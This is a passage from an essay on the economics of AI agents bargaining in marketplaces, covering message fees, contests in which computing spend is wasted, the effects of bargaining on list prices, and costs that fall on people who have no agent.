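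Other countries had worse results. Jørgensen and colleagues report that spreads rose by 15% in Italy after a fee with no exemptions for useful orders. In Canada, the regulator began charging for messages as well as trades. *Do retail traders suffer from high frequency traders?* (Malinova, Park and Riordan, 2013) reports that trades, quotes and cancellations then fell by 30% and spreads rose by 9%. Jørgensen and colleagues attribute Oslo's better result to its exemptions, which is plausible, but comparing three markets with different traders can't prove it.

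A marketplace for agents could copy parts of Oslo's rule by giving each user 70 free messages per completed deal, then charging for repeated demands but not for offers that concede something or add a useful term. Agents would soon learn to concede one cent at a time, so the marketplace would need a minimum concession. Oslo closed a similar loophole by ignoring trades worth less than 500 kroner, which stops traders from making tiny purchases to improve their ratio of orders to trades. Tying free messages to completed deals would also be hard on someone who compares 50 plumbers and hires none, so a monthly allowance would be fairer.

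A rate limit is simpler. A seller might answer each user at most 20 times an hour, however rich the user is. But the limit would treat trivial and urgent questions alike, and it would have to apply to each person rather than each agent, or users would run more agents to get around it.

Ideally, the fee for each message would equal the cost it imposes on others. At a fortieth of a cent per search, the agent in the airfare example would have to pay $50 to save $20, so it would stop much sooner. Andrei and Garlappi (2025), in *The Quiet Hand of Regulation*, note that the usual remedies require either precise knowledge of the harm or frictionless bargaining. They propose payments based on how far each participant's behaviour is from the market average and on a result everyone can observe. In an agent marketplace, heavy senders could pay light senders at a rate tied to the total server bill, so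 nobody would have to estimate the harm from each message.

### Effort spent on dividing the same gain

Agents also use computing to win a larger share of a fixed gain. The two users bear most of the cost, though the data centres also affect people who live nearby. The sale price alone doesn't show this cost.

In 1980, the economist Gordon Tullock described a contest that fits this situation. Suppose two users are haggling over $20, and each one's share of the money equals their share of the total spending on computing. If they spend *x* and *y*, the first user ends up with

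20*x* / (*x* + *y*) − *x*.

When the other user spends $5, the first user does best by spending $5 too, which brings in $10 and leaves $5 after costs. Spending $4 would leave $4.89, and spending $6 would leave $4.91. The same is true for the other user, so both spend $5. They split the $20 equally, which they could have done without spending anything, and lose half of it on computing. When Millner and Pratt had people play a contest of this kind in 1989, the players spent 56% of the prize.

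Cheaper computing doesn't reduce this waste by itself. If the price halves, each user can buy twice as much computing for $5 and still has as much reason to spend the $5. The waste becomes negligible only when more computing stops improving the result. If an agent gains nothing from using more than five cents' worth, the two users together lose at most ten cents of the $20.

Tullock's general formula raises each side's spending to a power, *r*, before comparing the two amounts. Two equal rivals together spend *r*/2 of the prize, as long as *r* is no more than 2. In the example above, *r* is 1. When *r* is 0.1, extra spending barely affects the split, and the rivals spend 5% of the prize. They spend all of it when *r* is 2, because a small lead in spending then wins most of the money.

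More messages from the same model probably have a low *r* once both agents understand the deal. Liang and Xu's agents, for instance, gained no significant benefit from extra rounds. But better models did win better prices in Project Deal. Suppose an upgrade costs $1 per deal and wins $2.50 from an opponent with the ordinary model. Each user gains by upgrading, whatever the other does. If both upgrade, the price returns to where it was and together they are $2 worse off. Some of that $2 may still be well spent, since stronger models also found better contracts in the wholesale experiment.

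Estimates of what a negotiation costs in computing are hard to find. Clagg reports engineers' claim that a well-built agent could consider 10,000 options for a fraction of a penny, but gives no measurement. A rough calculation suggests that long negotiations could cost far more. AI companies generally charge by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. Suppose the price is $5 per million tokens, each message is 100 tokens long, and an agent rereads the whole conversation before every reply. Over 300 messages, the two agents together would read about 4.5 million tokens, at a cost of about $22. If rereading cost a tenth as much, the total would still be a little over $2, which is trivial for a wholesale contract but a lot for a used book.

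### People who pay the list price

Bargaining can also raise prices for people who don't bargain. Gill and Thanassoulis (2009), in *The impact of bargaining on markets with price takers*, model shops that sell to some customers at a list price and negotiate with others. A customer who bargains can always fall back on the list price, so a shop can't charge them more than that. Shops would normally cut their list prices to win customers from each other, but if most customers bargain, a cut attracts few people and lowers the most the shop can charge those who bargain. Shops therefore compete less on the list price.

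The 2007 version of the paper, *Too Many Bargainers Spoil The Broth*, gives a formula for the list price. If customers' values are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the product costs nothing to make, the list price is

(1 − *b* + *bq*) / ((*N* + 1)(1 − *b*) + 2*bq*),

where *N* is the number of sellers, *b* is the share of customers who bargain, and *q* is the share of those bargainers who ask only one seller for a discount. The table applies the model to five sellers, with $100 as the most anyone would pay. It assumes that 60% of bargainers ask one seller and the rest ask two.

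| Customers who bargain | List price | Average best quote for a bargainer |
|---|---|---|
| None | $16.67 | – |
| 10% | $17.39 | $9.62 |
| 50% | $22.22 | $11.91 |
| 90% | $38.10 | $17.61 |

Anyone who starts to bargain gets a lower price but slightly raises prices for everyone else. In an example from Gill and Thanassoulis, once 90% of customers bargain, their average quote is higher than the price everyone paid when nobody bargained. Customers as a whole do best in this example when 22% of them bargain.

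Most of the price increase is a transfer from customers to sellers. But someone who values the product at $30 and doesn't bargain will no longer buy it at $38.10. Since another copy costs nothing to make, that lost sale is a net loss of $30.

Whether this would happen with AI agents depends mainly on how many sellers each agent asks. British survey data in the 2007 paper suggest that about half of people who shopped around for an estate agent visited only one. An AI agent could easily ask all five sellers. If 90% of buyers bargained, and 1% of those bargainers asked only one seller while the rest asked two, the list price would be $17.64 and bargainers would pay less than $1 on average. Agents that compare offers would therefore remove most of the harm, although asking every seller adds to the message load. An agent that accepts the first proposal it receives, as those in Magentic Marketplace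 usually did, puts little more pressure on sellers than one that asks only one seller.

The last few people without agents could still face high prices. If 99.9% of customers bargained and 1% of them asked only one seller, the list price would rise to about $42, because almost nobody would be left to pay it. Sellers might even stop offering list prices, which the model doesn't allow. The model also treats every quote as final, whereas agents could make counteroffers. In another model, Gill and Thanassoulis find that bargainers make collusion easier because a seller that cuts its list price wins fewer customers.

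### The street without agents

Some deals impose costs on people who are not customers. Suppose a truck can take either of two streets and would cause £1.20 of harm from fumes on each. Taking the second street costs the driver 40p more. Agents for the first street's residents pay the driver 80p to take it anyway. Those residents gain 40p and so does the driver, but the £1.20 of harm now falls on the second street.

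The residents of the second street have no agents, and they now suffer the £1.20 of harm. The fumes have only moved, and the longer drive cost 40p. The marketplace records an 80p gain from a deal that left society 40p worse off. If agents made the same deal for 200 trucks a day, they would waste £80 a day while appearing to create £160.

Krier would include the second street's residents in the negotiation. In the essay, the agents of 10,000 residents near a factory form a coalition almost instantly and name a joint price for accepting more pollution. If the second street's residents had a right to clean air and an agent to defend it, they would demand £1.20. Adding the driver's 40p would bring the cost of diverting the truck to £1.60, more than the first street would pay, so the truck would take the shorter route.

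The result is less fair if drivers have the right to use both streets. The second street's agents would then have to pay about 80p to keep the truck away, because the first street's agents would offer up to £1.20 for it to leave and the driver saves 40p by staying. The truck's owner would collect that 80p for taking the shorter route, which the truck would have taken anyway. Other owners might threaten to use the second street to collect the same payment.

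Krier's solution also requires someone to measure the fumes, courts that can enforce payment, and an agent for everyone. Krier suggests generous public credits for health care and democratic decisions, but not for disputes over garage parking. Fumes that do two pence of harm to each home look more like the parking dispute. Krier also suggests a general computing allowance, which would let residents decide for themselves whether the fumes were worth contesting.

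Even then, some people would have no agent in the negotiation. A child can't instruct one, and a family that moves in next year doesn't yet know it has an interest in the street. A council could represent them by setting a default charge, such as 2p for each home without an agent. With sixty such homes on the second street, the charge would be £1.20, and diverting the truck would no longer pay. This is close to an ordinary pollution tax, because a public authority estimates the harm, and Krier hoped bargaining could replace such taxes. But it needs far less information than a separate negotiation for every resident, and it protects people who have never heard of the market.

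### What a market operator would need to record

To detect these costs, an operator would have to record more than prices and completed deals:

- **Requests:** every message, including those that led to no deal, along with the person behind it and the computing needed to answer it.
- **Bargaining effort:** which model each side used and what it cost. Repeating a sample of negotiations with cheaper models would help show whether the extra spending created better deals or only changed who got the money.
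- **Prices without an agent:** list prices and what people without agents paid, starting before most customers have one.
- **Effects on others:** truck routes, delivery times and cancelled bookings, along with surveys of people nearby who don't use the market.

These records could reveal where people live and what they buy, so the operator should publish totals rather than individual deals. An operator that earns a commission on each deal has little reason to look for harm, so a regulator would probably have to require most of this. Where agents bargain privately, there may be no operator to ask. Airlines can still count the searches they answer, and a council can detect the diversion by counting trucks on both streets, without seeing any contracts.
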